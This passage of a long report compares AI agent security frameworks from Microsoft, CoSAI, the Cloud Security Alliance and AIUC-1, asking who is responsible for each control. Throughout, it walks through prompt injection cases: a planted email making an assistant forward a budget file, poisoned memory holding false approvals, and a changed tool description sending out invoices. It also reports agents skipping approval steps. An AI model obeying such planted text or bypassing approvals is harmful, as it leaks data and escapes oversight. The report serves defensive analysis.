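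**Identity.** Each agent should have its own identity, with a named human owner and a stated purpose. It should never share a user's identity, because if a file then goes missing, the logs can't show whether the user sent it, the agent sent it for the user, or the agent sent it on its own initiative. The July post describes how permissions grow. A team gives an agent broad read access because that is quick, then adds broad write access so the agent can fix the problems it finds, and nobody later narrows either. Microsoft recommends keeping the agent's standing permissions minimal and granting more only for the length of a task.

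Microsoft sells a tool for this, Entra Agent ID, which is a directory of agents' identities. According to Sakhnov, a new agent identity has no permissions by default. This makes good practice easier, but the customer decides which permissions to grant and can still grant too many.

A separate identity also doesn't solve the office assistant's problem. Microsoft advises organisations that an agent fetching data for a user should inherit that user's permissions. This stops the assistant from showing one employee another's personnel record. But the user is allowed to read the budget file and send email, so the assistant can do both when a stranger instructs it to in a message.

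An attacker who can put text where an agent will read it can often get that text stored in the agent's memory, and Microsoft's red team has found that email is the main route. A planted email might ask the assistant to note that its user has approved sending files to a certain address, and that note would remain after the email was deleted. Stored conversations belong to the application layer, so under PaaS the customer would be responsible for securing them. Microsoft advises organisations to audit memory stores regularly, but presents this as a way to protect personal data. A team that audited memory only for personal details could easily miss a false approval.

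**Autonomy.** Some agents start work without a user, so nobody is waiting for the result and a strange action is more likely to go unnoticed. Microsoft's defence-in-depth post therefore recommends that people approve high-stakes actions and that ordinary code decide when to ask them. If the model decides, an injected instruction can lead it to skip the approval.

Tests by Microsoft's red team support this advice but also show its limits. The team saw agents bypass approval because of a policy that an attacker had planted in memory. A rule in code should prevent this, but it would not stop people from ignoring approval prompts, which the team also saw.

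### What Microsoft's products leave to developers

Microsoft's safety page for Agent Framework names different parties again, calling security a shared responsibility "between Agent Framework and application developers". Agent Framework is software, so it can't hold a responsibility the way a company can. It supplies the building blocks, while developers must validate inputs, secure the flow of data and configure tools. They must also limit the length and rate of requests, because Microsoft doesn't know what is reasonable for each application.

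This fairly closely matches the PaaS column, where the customer owns plugin configuration and the application's safety system. But the defaults make the customer's share larger than the diagram suggests. By default, an agent built with the framework calls all its tools without asking for approval. If a developer connected a mail tool and a shared drive and changed nothing else, the agent could act on the planted email without anyone's approval.

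The advice on the page is good. Messages to the model carry one of four roles, and Microsoft assigns each a level of trust.

| Role of the message | Where it comes from | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| System | The developer | Highest |
| User | The person using the agent | None |
| Assistant | The model's earlier replies | None |
| Tool | The results of tool calls | None |

The separate tool role, which AICM's audit points lack, keeps a stranger's email from carrying the same label as the user's request. Microsoft also treats the inputs the model chooses for a tool as untrusted, so the mail tool should check the recipient's address against a list of permitted addresses.

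Add-ons that supply memory or background documents can bypass the labels because they can insert messages under any role, including system. A false approval stored in memory could therefore come back with the highest level of trust. Microsoft tells developers to attach only add-ons they trust, but even a trustworthy add-on can fetch poisoned text.

Labels also depend on the model following them. In *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026), Microsoft concedes that most agents in use rely on either a defensive system prompt or a home-made list of permitted actions, and that both can fail silently. The post announced FIDES, an addition to Agent Framework that Microsoft describes as a deterministic defence using labels and information-flow control. In general, information-flow control means that ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a policy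 before any sensitive action. For example, after the office assistant reads a stranger's email, the software could treat everything the model produces as tainted and refuse to send an attachment in response to that output, even if the model was fooled by the email.

This is a much stronger protection than a filter because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack. Microsoft can supply the mechanism, but the developer is better placed to decide which sources are untrusted and which tools are sensitive, because the developer knows what the agent is for. A careless policy would let the attack through, while an overly strict one would stop the assistant from sending any file after it had read outside mail.

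Microsoft plays a larger part in securing agents built with Copilot Studio. In January 2026, it described a check that its security product Defender can run before each action an agent takes. The agent pauses and sends Defender the planned action, its inputs, the results of earlier steps and some context about the user. Defender then allows or blocks the action. In one scenario, an agent starts work on every message that arrives in a company's invoice mailbox. An outsider sends a message that looks like an invoice but contains hidden instructions to search the company's internal documents and email back the results. Defender blocks the search before it runs, records this in the agent's history and alerts the security team.

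Microsoft presents this and two similar cases as illustrations and gives no figures for how often Defender catches such attacks or blocks legitimate work. Still, the check runs at the right time, after the model has chosen an action and before the action is carried out. It also complicates the rule that whoever performs a task is responsible for it, because Microsoft performs the check but the customer has to enable it. Microsoft advises organisations to verify that their Copilot Studio agents have runtime protection.

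Customers also have to work out the details of logging, and the advice on two of Microsoft's product pages can conflict. One tells Foundry customers to log the data they share with remote MCP servers. The other tells Agent Framework developers not to turn on the setting that records the full text of messages and tool calls in a live system, because it can expose personal information. Both instructions are reasonable, and a developer could follow both by keeping a separate, well-protected record of what goes to outside tools. A developer who followed only the second would have little evidence for investigating an attack like the one on the finance department. The telemetry might show that the agent had called the bank-detail service as usual, but not that it had sent thirty unpaid invoices with the call.

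## The CoSAI risk map and its list of roles

Microsoft also belongs to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose list of roles is much longer than Microsoft's. CoSAI launched in July 2024 under the standards body OASIS Open. It has more than 45 partner organisations, including Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, according to CoSAI's *Addressing What's Next in Securing Enterprise AI*. All of CoSAI's technical work draws on a risk map, which connects the parts of an AI system to the risks they face, the controls that reduce those risks and the parties responsible for the controls. CoSAI calls these parties personas.

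### Where the map came from and its current version

Google drew the original map for its Secure AI Framework and donated it to CoSAI in September 2025, according to OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025). Google's version had only two roles, model creator and model consumer. In October 2025, CoSAI replaced a single "Agent/Plugins" box with separate components for an agent's reasoning, tools, memory, retrieved content and instructions. The map now has 23 components and 35 controls, which refer to 36 risks.

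The CoSAI risk map has no version number. It is a public set of files that contributors keep editing, and in April 2026 the project's front page listed no releases. The documentation is also out of date. In April the front page still gave the two original roles, and the map's introduction lists seven personas, but the controls use eight. A company citing the map in a contract would need to attach a dated copy.

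### The eight personas

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), a separate document, uses the same personas as the risk map and defines them most fully. The last column of the table below gives the closest of AICM's five roles for each persona.

| Persona | What it does | Closest AICM role |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Develops, trains, evaluates and tunes models | Model provider |
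| Data provider | Supplies data for training, evaluation or use at run time | None |
| AI platform provider | Supplies computing power, APIs and services for hosting, training or running models | Cloud service provider |
| AI model serving | Runs and secures the environment in which a model answers requests | Orchestrated service provider |
| Agentic platform and framework provider | Supplies the frameworks and orchestration software with which agents plan and call tools | Orchestrated service provider |
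| Application developer | Builds models into applications, products or services | Application provider |
| AI system user | Uses AI applications without developing or deploying them | AI customer |
| AI system governance | Sets security objectives, measures controls and enforces compliance | AI customer |

CoSAI gives agent platforms and end users their own personas. The agent platform definition covers planning and tool calls, so it can't be confused with data-centre scheduling, as AICM's orchestration guidance can. At a law firm that subscribes to a finished assistant, the lawyers are system users and the risk committee is governance. The finance department that built the invoice agent is an application developer. CoSAI adds that an application developer is also a customer of its model and platform suppliers, which readers of AICM have to work out for themselves.

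Tool suppliers have no persona, just as they have no role in AICM. The closest fit for the bank-detail service is probably data provider, because the service supplies data that an application uses at run time. That persona's duties include checking the data's quality and tracking its origin, which are reasonable to expect of a company that confirms bank details. But they don't include describing a tool honestly or announcing changes to it. The persona fits even less well for the supplier of a tool that sends email or changes records, because such a tool mainly performs actions.

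### Prompt injection on the map

The map links three controls specifically to prompt injection. Seven general controls, such as red teaming and incident response, also apply to it, as they do to every risk.

| Control | Components it protects | Personas that own it |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training and testing | The model | Model provider, application developer |
| Input validation and sanitisation | Input handling in the application, the agent and the orchestration layer | Platform provider, model serving, agentic platform provider, application developer |
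| Output validation and sanitisation | Output handling in the same three places | Model serving, application developer |

Adversarial training and testing means making models robust to hostile prompts "in the context of their use in applications". The map names the model provider and the application developer as its owners. Both are needed, because the provider can retrain the model and the developer knows what the agent will read. The sensible division is for the provider to train the model and for the developer to test it and report which hostile prompts still work. The map doesn't divide the work between them, so a developer could assume that the provider's tests were enough.

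The other two controls, output validation and input validation, are harder to apply, as the office assistant's planted email shows. On the map, an email fetched by the mail tool passes through the orchestration layer's *output* handling to the reasoning core, the part of the agent that makes plans. Output validation applies to that handling, and the agent platform is not one of the control's owners. However, the map also lists tool responses among the material that the agent's *input* handling must keep separate from the user's commands. Input validation applies there, and the agent platform is one of the owners of that control. Whether the platform has to check the email therefore depends on which component the reader looks up.

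The same thing happens in the other direction when the model calls the mail tool to send the budget file. The map's arrows route this call through the orchestration layer's input handling, but input validation is defined as a control on hostile queries sent to a model, and this call comes from the model. Output validation fits better, because it covers model output on its way to "applications, extensions or users". But that control's owners don't include the agent platform, whose loop is often the only software that could stop the call.

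Despite this, the map is clearer than AICM about how to classify the email. It treats a tool's response as context, not a command, so a developer who labelled the email as the user's own words would clearly be wrong. The map also describes indirect injection as a weakness of the reasoning core, which keeps revising its plan as outside text arrives, but none of the three controls lists the reasoning core among the components it protects.

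A reader who looks up only prompt injection will also miss two of the most useful safeguards, agent permissions and user approval, because the map links them to a separate risk called "rogue actions". These controls would limit what the assistant could do after it had followed the instructions in the planted email. The separation is logical, since an agent can take a harmful action without any attacker, but a team told to deal with prompt injection might never read the entry on rogue actions.

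### Risks to tools and plugins

The map covers tools in more detail than AICM does, and several of its risks concern them directly. According to its entry for external tools, "deceptive descriptions on third-party tools" can trick an agent into harmful actions. Invariant Labs demonstrated this attack with its adding tool.

| Risk | Controls the map links to it |
|---|---|
| Tool source provenance | Agent permissions; model and data integrity management; secure-by-default tooling |
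| Tool registry tampering | Agent observability; secure connections between components; orchestrator and route integrity |
| Zombie and shadow MCP servers | Agent inventory; agent observability; component identity; secure connections |
| Insecure integrated component | Agent permissions; input validation; secure connections; model and data execution integrity; user education |

The map links all four risks to the agentic platform provider and the application developer, which in the invoice example are Microsoft and the finance department. The bank-detail company could own a control only if it qualified as one of the eight personas.

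The component identity control requires an agent to check, each time it calls a tool, that the tool's server is still the one listed in an official register. An encrypted connection proves only that the server holds the right key, so it wouldn't reveal that the company had withdrawn the server a month earlier. Checking the register on every call is better than an annual supplier review, but it wouldn't have stopped the invoice attack, because a developer at the supplier had changed the description of the registered server.

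Agent integrity management is more relevant here. Under this control, the platform compares a running agent's configuration with a registered baseline, which would have detected the change if the baseline had included a fingerprint of each tool's description. The map doesn't specify whether descriptions count as configuration, so someone would have to decide. The control's owners are the agentic platform provider, the platform provider and governance, but not the application developer, who chose the tool.

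The control for model and data integrity management, which includes digital signatures and proof of origin, has a similar mismatch. The map links it to tool source provenance, but its owners are the model provider, the data provider and the model-serving company, none of which normally chooses an agent's tools. The control's text is about the data and code used to produce models, so the link to tools may have come later than the list of owners.

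The map's best defence against the invoice theft is probably the agent permissions control. Under it, an agent filling in a form should share only the information that suits the context. The suggested tool is a reference monitor, software that checks every request against a policy. A monitor could limit the bank-detail check to a name and account number even if nobody noticed the new description.

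### Controls written for agents

Several of the CoSAI risk map's agent controls are detailed enough for an engineer to start work from, while AICM's control on agent boundaries is one short sentence.

Credential isolation applies to platforms that run agents for many customers, or tenants. An agent's credentials must work only for its own tenant, even when one agent hands a task to another. The platform issues separate credentials to each tenant, limits each token to a single task or session, and checks the tenant at every step of an MCP exchange. If an attacker hijacked the finance agent, its token would not work against another company on the same platform and would soon expire.

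The control wouldn't protect the office assistant, which sends its own user's file with that user's permission. It also has four owners: the agentic platform provider, the platform provider, the application developer and governance. The map leaves them to divide the work. Judging by their roles, the platform providers would presumably issue the tokens and the developer would request them.

The control on execution bounds requires the orchestration layer to limit how many turns an agent takes and how many tools it calls, and to stop the agent when it repeats itself. Frameworks should not allow unlimited runs by default. The control is meant to prevent runaway costs and loops rather than a theft that takes a single email.

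The rule for delegation is stricter than in most guidance. An agent acting for someone should be able to use only the permissions that both of them hold, and each further handover should narrow those permissions again. Otherwise, an employee who can't open the payroll could ask an agent with broader permissions to open it. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy.

### What the map does better and worse than a list

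With AICM, a company works out its role first and then chooses its controls. The CoSAI map also lets readers start from a risk. For example, someone who reads about an attack on MCP servers can look up the risk, find the controls and see who owns them. CoSAI's online explorer starts from a persona and shows its risks and controls. Because the map is stored as structured data, a company can load it into its own risk software, and automated checks keep the links between entries consistent.

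Those checks can't detect whether a link makes sense. The map assigns vulnerability management, which involves continually testing live infrastructure, to governance and end users. By definition, end users neither develop nor deploy AI, so a lawyer using the firm's finished assistant would have no infrastructure to test and no authority to run tests.

Some entries also link to other frameworks, such as OWASP's list of weaknesses, which has an exact match for prompt injection. CoSAI (2025) describes these links as best-effort and says the other frameworks' maintainers have not endorsed them. The links are useful for finding related guidance but are weak evidence that a company meets another standard.

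The map's greatest weakness compared with AICM is that it gives a buyer nothing to check. It has no audit tests, no questionnaire like the AI-CAIQ and no certification. The explorer leaves out scores and maturity grades by design. The text of the input validation control is a single sentence, "Block or restrict adversarial queries to AI models", so any supplier with a filter could claim to meet it. A CoSAI working group is developing a checklist and scorecard, which could help.

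### CoSAI's separate responsibility framework

The CoSAI risk map can assign one control to four owners. The AI Shared Responsibility Framework, which CoSAI's governing board approved on 26 May 2026, is meant to prevent this. Its central rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. An early proposal, *Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, considered simply adopting Microsoft's model, but noted that Microsoft wrote it before agents were in wide development and that it left out industry regulation.

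CoSAI divides an AI system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. Within a layer, the accountable party answers for the result, the responsible party does the work, and other parties support that work. One company can be both accountable and responsible.

**Injected instructions.** CoSAI works through a prompt injection attack on a customer-service chatbot that exposes personal data from a connected database.

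| Party | What it is accountable for |
|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's susceptibility to injection, and documenting its known weaknesses |
| Cloud or AI platform provider | Isolation between customers, which limits the damage |
| Application developer | Guardrails, input validation and limits on the data the chatbot can reach |
| Deploying organisation | Classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may access, and incident response |

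This division is better than AICM's, under which several companies each check whatever they consider their own input. Here the parties have different jobs, so an investigator can ask which one failed. If the chatbot could read the whole customer database when it needed only order numbers, the developer would be responsible for that, even if the model had been easy to manipulate.

The rule is less firm for text from outside. Another CoSAI table assigns accountability for each kind of text in a prompt. The customer is always accountable for what its users type. For retrieved documents, the application developer is accountable in a finished product, but the entry is "Shared" on a platform where customers build their own agents. The finance agent would fall under this entry if Copilot Studio counts as such a platform. An email that a tool fetches might instead come under "tool-calling prompts",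 for which the agentic platform provider is accountable. So the framework does not clearly make one party accountable for a planted email when customers build their own agents.

**Tool integrity.** CoSAI assigns roles for tools much more clearly, making the application developer accountable for plugins and data connections and the organisation that uses the application responsible, while everyone else supports them. The finance department is both developer and user, so it would have to vouch for the bank-detail service. CoSAI also gives agentic platform providers the primary responsibility for safety controls around tool execution, and developers support them.

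These two assignments can work together if the department approves the tool and Microsoft makes sure that calls to it run safely. Neither assignment clearly covers noticing a changed tool description. Doing so is part of vouching for the tool, but Microsoft's loop receives the new text. For tool poisoning, the framework refers readers to CoSAI's separate work on MCP security, which CoSAI's *Securing the AI Agent Revolution* (2026) introduces.

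CoSAI also varies accountability with an agent's independence, on a scale from L0 to L5. The user or organisation is accountable when a person starts or approves every action. The application developer is accountable when an agent carries out approved plans or works under supervision. When an agent mostly works alone, the developer and the agentic platform provider share accountability. This is an exception to the rule of one accountable party, and it applies to the agents that can do the most damage unnoticed.

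The framework's summary table contradicts itself about customers that run their own model on rented machines. It marks the application layer as both "Customer-owned" and "Provider-managed". According to the table's key, "Customer-owned" means that the provider offers no default controls, while "Provider-managed" means that the customer inherits the provider's controls. The appendix more sensibly leaves the application to the customer and access controls for the infrastructure to the provider, so a company should use the appendix instead of the table.

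**Evidence.** Unlike the map, the framework lists what each party should be able to show. A model provider should have red team results and documentation of its training data, and an agentic platform provider should have an independent SOC 2 report and documents on how people can override its agents. For the most independent agents, organisations should test the emergency stop every month or after each deployment. CoSAI leaves penalties for failure to laws and contracts. Its list of evidence to request from vendors covers model, platform, agentic and finished-product suppliers. The finance department would therefore know what to ask of Microsoft, but would have to write its own list for the bank-detail company.

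## Controls written for agents in CSA's draft supplement and AIUC-1

Much of AICM's guidance on tools and orchestration describes older kinds of software, but two other documents were written for agents. One is a draft supplement to AICM that the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) issued in March 2026 under the name CSA Labs. The other is AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) under which a company can have an AI agent tested and certified.

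### What the draft supplement proposes

The draft reviews version 1.0 of AICM domain by domain, using three ratings for how well the existing controls cover four agent architectures. It finds 24 gaps and proposes 24 new controls, including controls for injected content, tools an agent acquires at run time, and agent identity.

Considering several architectures makes sense because a control can work for one agent and be useless for another. The finance department's invoice agent has three tools, all connected before any analyst used it, so someone could have vetted them first. But an agent that can connect to new MCP servers by itself might start using a tool that didn't exist when the auditor visited. A review before deployment couldn't cover that tool, so a safeguard would have to work when the agent connects, for example by refusing any server that isn't on an approved list.

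Tool acquisition is probably the strongest of these three proposals. AICM's control on isolating tools (AIS-13) could limit what a newly acquired tool does on the company's machines, but it doesn't require anyone to decide whether the agent should have the tool.

The case for a new control on identity is weaker. AICM already has a domain for identity and access management, and under version 1.1 the platform's auditor checks that each agent has its own access token. A new control would still have more authority than audit guidance, and it could cover the permissions that customers give their agents, which the customer's audit under AIS-11 leaves out.

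### Whether AICM leaves out injected content

The draft rates indirect injection through tool content as missing from AICM. This is the office assistant's problem with the planted email.

AIS-09 and AIS-15 both cover an email that a tool passes to a model, so "missing" is too strong. AIS-09, on input validation, doesn't limit input to what a user types, and AIS-15, on separating instructions from data, applies to the email as data. Bregkou also lists prompt injection among the threats that AICM's Model Security domain addresses, although Virtualization Review's summary of that domain left it out.

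The draft is partly right, though, because neither control mentions tools or retrieved content. A company could check only what its users type and believe in good faith that it had met AIS-09. "Partly covered" would be a fairer rating.

If AICM didn't cover the subject, a supplier could tell a customer that AICM requires nothing of it for planted emails. The text supports the broader reading, under which the customer can reply that the supplier has to explain why it doesn't check those emails.

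The clearest evidence for the broader reading is the phrase "all input sources" in the guidance on AIS-09, but that guidance belongs to version 1.1, which came out three months after the draft. When the draft came out, guidance for version 1.0 was already available in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM Implementation & Auditing Guidelines (Frameworks)* (2025), released on 22 October, which covered all 243 controls and gave recommendations for each role. CSA Labs could therefore have checked its ratings against official guidance, though that guidance may not have included the phrase "all input sources".

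### The draft's standing

Version 1.1 shows no clear sign of the draft's influence. It has only four more controls than version 1.0, so it can't have added all 24 proposals unless it also dropped about 20 existing controls. Bregkou says the revised text is synchronised with the current Cloud Controls Matrix and doesn't mention any of the proposals. Virtualization Review describes a release made up of the controls spreadsheet, the AI-CAIQ, two sets of guidelines and the comparisons with other frameworks, with no supplement for agents. Some of the draft's ideas may have reached the guidance without credit, since the audit text on separate tokens is close to what a control on agent identity would require. But other groups besides CSA Labs were also recommending separate identities for agents.

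The 24 controls are therefore proposals. A company that claims to follow AICM has not promised to carry them out, and a STAR for AI listing is no evidence that it has. Bregkou credits version 1.1 to the Alliance's Security Controls Catalog Working Group and wider research community, with help from outside reviewers. Until the working group adopts the draft's controls, a company could ask its suppliers about them, but it should consult AICM itself to check any claim that AICM lacks something.

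The Cloud Security Alliance has announced an official extension of AICM, the Catastrophic Risk Annex, which is supported by the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving and is planned to roll out in four phases from June 2026 to December 2027. The annex covers loss of human oversight, uncontrolled systems and other large-scale, irreversible harm, with an emphasis on what companies can test in live systems. Some of those tests might also be useful for ordinary agents. But the annex is meant for much larger problems than an assistant forwarding one budget file, so it may not fill the gaps that the draft identified.

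### How AIUC-1 certification works

A company that sells an agent can commission a SOC 2 report on its security controls, but the report doesn't have to show whether a malicious email can hijack the agent. AIUC-1 is meant to cover this kind of risk. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes it as a compliance framework for vendors of AI agents, positioned as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". The certificate attests to the agent as well as to how well the vendor runs its business.

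Holders of AIUC-1 certificates include UiPath, which makes business automation software, and Cursor, the coding agent that Invariant Labs tricked into giving away login keys in 2025. UiPath received its certificate on 9 March, according to *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?*, a page that promotes an open-source testing tool. ConductAtlas' *Cursor Security Practices* (2026) recorded a change in Cursor's published terms on 27 August, from listing only a SOC 2 report to also listing AIUC-1 and two ISO certificates.

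Certification has four steps, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*: agreeing the scope, collecting evidence, testing the agent and writing the final audit report. Different organisations do different parts of the work. BSI, the British standards company, audits an organisation's AI governance, policies, processes and operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, quoted by the audit firm Schellman, says Schellman's audits work alongside AIUC's own technical evaluations. Those evaluations put an agent through thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents.

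Sensiba, another audit firm, says an accredited auditor must also review production code, configuration and logs. These are much stronger evidence than a Level 1 self-assessment in the STAR registry. From the configuration, an auditor could see whether the office assistant actually needs a person's approval before it emails an attachment.

According to Fin, the certificate is valid for 12 months, with technical tests at least every three months. But *What to Make of AIUC-1* notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A buyer who sees a certificate in its eleventh month should therefore ask for the results of the latest quarterly tests. The vendor may have changed the agent's model, prompts or tools since the audit, and any such change could affect how the agent responds to a planted instruction.

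There is some reason for caution about AIUC-1's independence, because AIUC both writes the standard and carries out technical evaluations under it. Outside firms do the audits, which helps, but most public descriptions of the standard come from companies that sell audits, tests or agents. Sensiba, for example, calls AIUC-1 "the most technically grounded certification available for AI agents today" while announcing its own provisional accreditation to audit against it. *What to Make of AIUC-1* is more reserved, and says the certificate's value will depend on how its structure, governance and market acceptance hold up.

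### Prompt injection and tool calls under AIUC-1

AIUC-1 groups its requirements into six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Each requirement is labeled with a letter for its area and a number. The requirements below apply most directly to the office assistant.

| Requirement | What it could mean for the office assistant |
|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness testing (B001) | Testers send it planted emails and record whether it obeys |
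| Detection of adversarial input (B002) | The vendor notices when someone is attacking it |
| Input filtering (B005) | A filter blocks some planted emails before the model reads them |
| Prevention of unauthorised agent actions (B006) | It can't send files in ways that go beyond its purpose |
| Restriction of unsafe tool calls (D003) | Software checks the call to the mail tool |
| Outside testing of tool calls (D004) | Testers try to make it misuse the mail tool |

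The requirement numbers are not entirely reliable. LatticeFlow AI's catalogue of the requirements lists input filtering as B004 and unauthorised actions as B005, perhaps because it follows a different edition or uses its own numbering. A contract should quote a requirement's name and edition as well as its number.

B001 is the most important of these for injected instructions. Resilient Cyber explains it as testing whether someone can manipulate an agent into actions it shouldn't take, through prompt injection, tool poisoning or a chain of steps. Unlike AIS-15, B001 concerns the agent's behaviour, not the mechanism behind it. A vendor with weak labels could still do well on B001 if a rule in ordinary software always stopped the agent from sending out the budget file.

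That makes B001 the better guide to whether an agent is safe to use, provided that the tests include the right attacks. Testers who just typed hostile requests into the chat window would be testing only direct injection. To test for the planted email, they have to put instructions where the agent will read them, such as its inbox and shared drive. A total of thousands of scenarios doesn't show how many were of this kind or how many succeeded, so a buyer should ask for both figures.

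The filtering requirement is less demanding. In LatticeFlow AI's wording, it requires companies to use "automated moderation tools" to block input that is malicious or breaks a policy before the system processes it. Moderation tools are good at recognising threats and abuse, but they might not flag a polite request to forward a file.

The requirements on tool calls apply closer to the point where the damage happens. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the main one requires companies to have safeguards that stop tool calls from "executing unauthorized actions, accessing restricted information, or making decisions beyond their ...". In the attack on the finance department, the agent was allowed to call the bank-detail service, so a check on the tool's name would have found nothing wrong. But the call was meant to check an account number, and sending thirty unpaid invoices with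 it went well beyond that purpose. To enforce "intended scope", a vendor would therefore have to check what each call contains.

AIUC-1 has also moved towards tool integrity. The edition of 15 April 2026 updated or added 14 requirements and 23 controls, according to CraftedTrust's *AIUC-1 Q2 2026*, which doesn't separate the new ones from the revised ones. CraftedTrust, a vendor in this market, describes a shift towards approved interfaces, verified identities, logged actions and monitored third parties. Verifying identities wouldn't have stopped the invoice attack, which came from the real server. Monitoring might have, if it had compared the tool's description with the approved one.

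Quarterly tests alone are too infrequent to catch such a change, but they could show whether the vendor has a safeguard that works between tests. For example, a tester could run a harmless tool, wait for the vendor to approve it, then rewrite its description and see whether the agent accepts the new text.

Companies can also run tests themselves. *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?* offers 209 tests across four protocols and counts 15 of 20 AIUC-1 requirements as covered. It reports 100% coverage of security, but the four requirements it lists under security don't include B006, on unauthorised actions. The finance department could use such tests to find obvious weaknesses before paying an outside tester, though running them itself wouldn't satisfy a requirement for outside testing.

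### One certified vendor in place of five roles

AICM starts with the division of work between companies, while AIUC-1 starts with a finished agent and the company that offers it.

| | AICM | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | Five roles | The company whose agent is certified |
| Evidence on injected instructions | Each company's filters, formatting and tests | Attacks on the agent |
| Outside involvement | None at Level 1; audit or certification at Level 2 | Audit each year, tests every three months |
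| Tool supplier | No role of its own | A third party that the vendor should monitor |
| Customer | A role with its own guidance | Usually the reader of the certificate |

AIUC-1 is much easier to use for the law firm that subscribes to a finished assistant. If a planted email makes the assistant forward a client's file during a test, the assistant has failed, and the firm doesn't need to work out whether the model, the loop or the mail tool was at fault. The vendor has to find and fix the cause. It may have to ask its model provider for a more resistant model, or it can restrict the mail tool.

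This approach also avoids a weakness in AICM, under which a model provider, a platform and an application provider can each show a reasonable filter without anyone testing the three together.

Even if a vendor has a certificate, someone still has to divide the work inside the agent. A small company that builds on another company's model can't retrain the model, and it may have no right to inspect its tool suppliers' servers. AICM at least lists what the model provider should document and what its auditor will look for. The law firm can therefore look for the certificate, while its vendor can use AICM to decide what to demand from suppliers.

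The certificate is also less useful once customers change the agent. Suppose the law firm connects its certified assistant to a document archive and lets it send messages without approval. The vendor's tests may not have included the archive, and the testers might have relied on the approval step as a safeguard. The AIUC-1 certificate largely excludes the firm's part of this arrangement, whereas AICM's customer guidance has the firm assess how the service connects to the firm's own systems.

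The finance department is in a harder position because it built its own agent. A certificate for one of Microsoft's agents would not cover the department's instructions or its choice of tools. The department could apply for its own certificate, since Dattani says AIUC-1 is for organisations that deploy AI as well as those that develop it. But the cost might be hard to justify for an internal agent that only a few analysts use. The department could get much of the benefit by having someone outside the team attack the agent every few months.

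AIUC-1 places no duties on the bank-detail company unless it has an agent to certify. AIUC does recognise the risk, since its submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, agreed with the Board's account of AI's main risks. These include dependence on third parties, unexpected changes by providers and unauthorised actions, all of which were involved in the invoice attack. Under AIUC-1, the agent's vendor must manage these risks from the outside, by choosing tools carefully and limiting what it sends to them.

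### What the mapping between AICM and AIUC-1 shows

The Alliance has compared AICM's 247 controls with the requirements of AIUC-1 and several other frameworks. "No gap" means the other framework covers an AICM control, and "full gap" means it doesn't. Bregkou gives these results for version 1.1. AIC4 is a German government catalogue of criteria for AI cloud services.

| Framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap | Alliance's rating of alignment |
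|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4 | 210 | 34 | 3 | Highest |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 | High |
| AIUC-1, second quarter of 2026 | 70 | 73 | 104 | High |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 | Moderate |
| NIST's AI risk documents | 18 | 119 | 110 | Lower |

AIUC-1 has the second-highest number of full gaps but shares the second-highest rating. Bregkou's explanation is that 97 of the 104 full gaps are ordinary enterprise controls, on subjects such as physical security, staff, devices and business continuity. AIUC-1 deliberately leaves these to ISO/IEC 27001, its privacy extension ISO/IEC 27701, and SOC 2. Of the other 150 controls, AIUC-1 fully covers 47%, partly covers 49% and misses 5%.

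The figure of 104 makes AIUC-1 look weaker than it is, but removing the 97 is fair only for a vendor that also has the other certificates. Cursor lists ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 as well as AIUC-1, which is how the standard is meant to be used. A vendor with AIUC-1 alone could have a well-tested agent but no plan for a stolen laptop that holds the agent's credentials.

The remaining seven full gaps are subjects that Bregkou considers genuine additions in AICM. One of them is AIS-15, on prompt injection. AIUC-1 does address prompt injection, by requiring tests of whether attacks work. AIS-15 is probably still listed as a full gap because it requires a particular kind of mechanism, which fits Bregkou's description of it as "prompt-injection as a positive control". The gap for STA-09, on listing a service's components, seems more serious, because such a list helps a vendor trace a malicious connector.

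The mapping also runs in one direction. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to AIUC-1 Mapping*, an earlier draft based on version 1.0 and open for review until 28 December 2025, was meant to help companies with an AIUC-1 certificate meet AICM's requirements. It therefore lists AICM's controls and matches them to AIUC-1, so its totals don't show what AIUC-1 has that AICM lacks. For example, they don't show that AICM, unlike AIUC-1, has no general requirement for outsiders to attack an agent every three months.

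Each control also counts once, whatever its importance, so a data centre's door locks count as much as the separation of instructions from data. The choice of what to count matters too, because two accurate figures can give very different impressions of the same comparison. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* compares AICM's earlier set of 243 controls with NIST's general catalogue of security controls and gives each AICM control a percentage for coverage. The average is 74.4%, but only 37 of the controls, about 15%, reach the band it calls full coverage.

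The Alliance rated AIUC-1 "High" by judgement rather than calculation, and it isn't neutral because, according to Sensiba, it helped develop AIUC-1. Still, Bregkou publishes the unflattering totals alongside the rating and explains the difference. The totals will soon be out of date because AIUC-1 changes every quarter and the mapping covers only one edition.

The totals leave out the roles, which is their main limitation for dividing responsibility. If AIUC-1 has "no gap" on a control that several roles share, an audit of the agent's vendor may cover the vendor's part. The customer still has to do its own part, and the vendor's certificate is not evidence that the customer has done so.

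## One agent entered into each matrix

Suppose a home insurer receives about 2,000 emails a day about claims. Its claims handlers, none of whom can program, build a typical AI assistant on a low-code platform by picking tools from menus and typing instructions in ordinary English. When an email arrives, the assistant finds the claim, reads any attachments, updates the record and replies to the claimant.

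### The four companies behind the claims assistant

The platform company runs the orchestration loop, and a second company supplies the model. The insurer owns the mailbox and the claims database. Claimants send scanned forms and old word-processor files, so the handlers also connected a document converter that turns each attachment into plain text. A small third firm runs the converter on its own machines and offers it through an MCP server.

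| Company | AICM | Microsoft's model | CoSAI map | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
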